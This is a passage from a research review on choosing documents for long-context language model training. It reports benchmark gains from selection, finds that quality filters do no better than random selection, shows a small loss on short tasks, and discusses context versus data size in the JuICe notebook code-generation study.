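Discarding more than 98% of the documents improved both scores. The remaining 51,959 held at least 6.6 billion tokens, enough for all of training without repeating any text. Each row comes from a single training run, but a version of the method that uses less compute, scoring only the first half of the 128,000 tokens, beat random selection by 3.28 points on RULER over three runs. With that version, HELMET results were worse at a cut-off of 8% than at 5%.

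Selecting for general quality did not help here. Filters based on how predictable or compressible a document is did no better than random selection, and neither did a judge model used to find links between distant passages. Quality filtering probably helped Wicks and colleagues more because their raw web text contained so many bad translations.

As in translation, the improvement was uneven. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the score for recalling a stated fact rose from 62.8 to 83.5. Scores for answering questions about long documents changed by at most 1.1 points on HELMET, and scores for tracking a variable's value through a text or combining information from many places did not improve consistently.

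The loss on short tasks was small and did not come from the selection. The model averaged 60.1 on seven short tests before the extra training and between 59.0 and 59.5 afterwards, across the methods of choosing documents. When two-thirds of the training text was short, the average was 59.8 with both random and selected long documents. With OLMo 3 7B, a larger model, selection raised the RULER average by 7.31 points and lowered the short-test average by 0.23.

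Evidence from programming is older and less direct. Agashe, Iyer and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *JuICe*, trained models to write the next piece of code in a notebook, a document that alternates between code and written explanations. They varied the amount of context and the number of training examples, but did not select examples for needing context. These are the results for their best type of model:

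| Preceding blocks given | Training examples | BLEU | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 7.92 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 17.03 | 1.33% |
| 3 | 1,518,049 | 20.92 | 5.71% |

Adding two more blocks of context appears to help more than using 15 times as many training examples when outputs are scored by BLEU, but less when they are scored by exact match. Neither measure is reliable when correct code can take many forms, and Agashe and colleagues found that 15% of the apparent errors they examined did the same thing as the reference in different code. They also did not train a model on all the examples with only one block of context, so we can't tell from the results whether a larger training set would make up for missing context.
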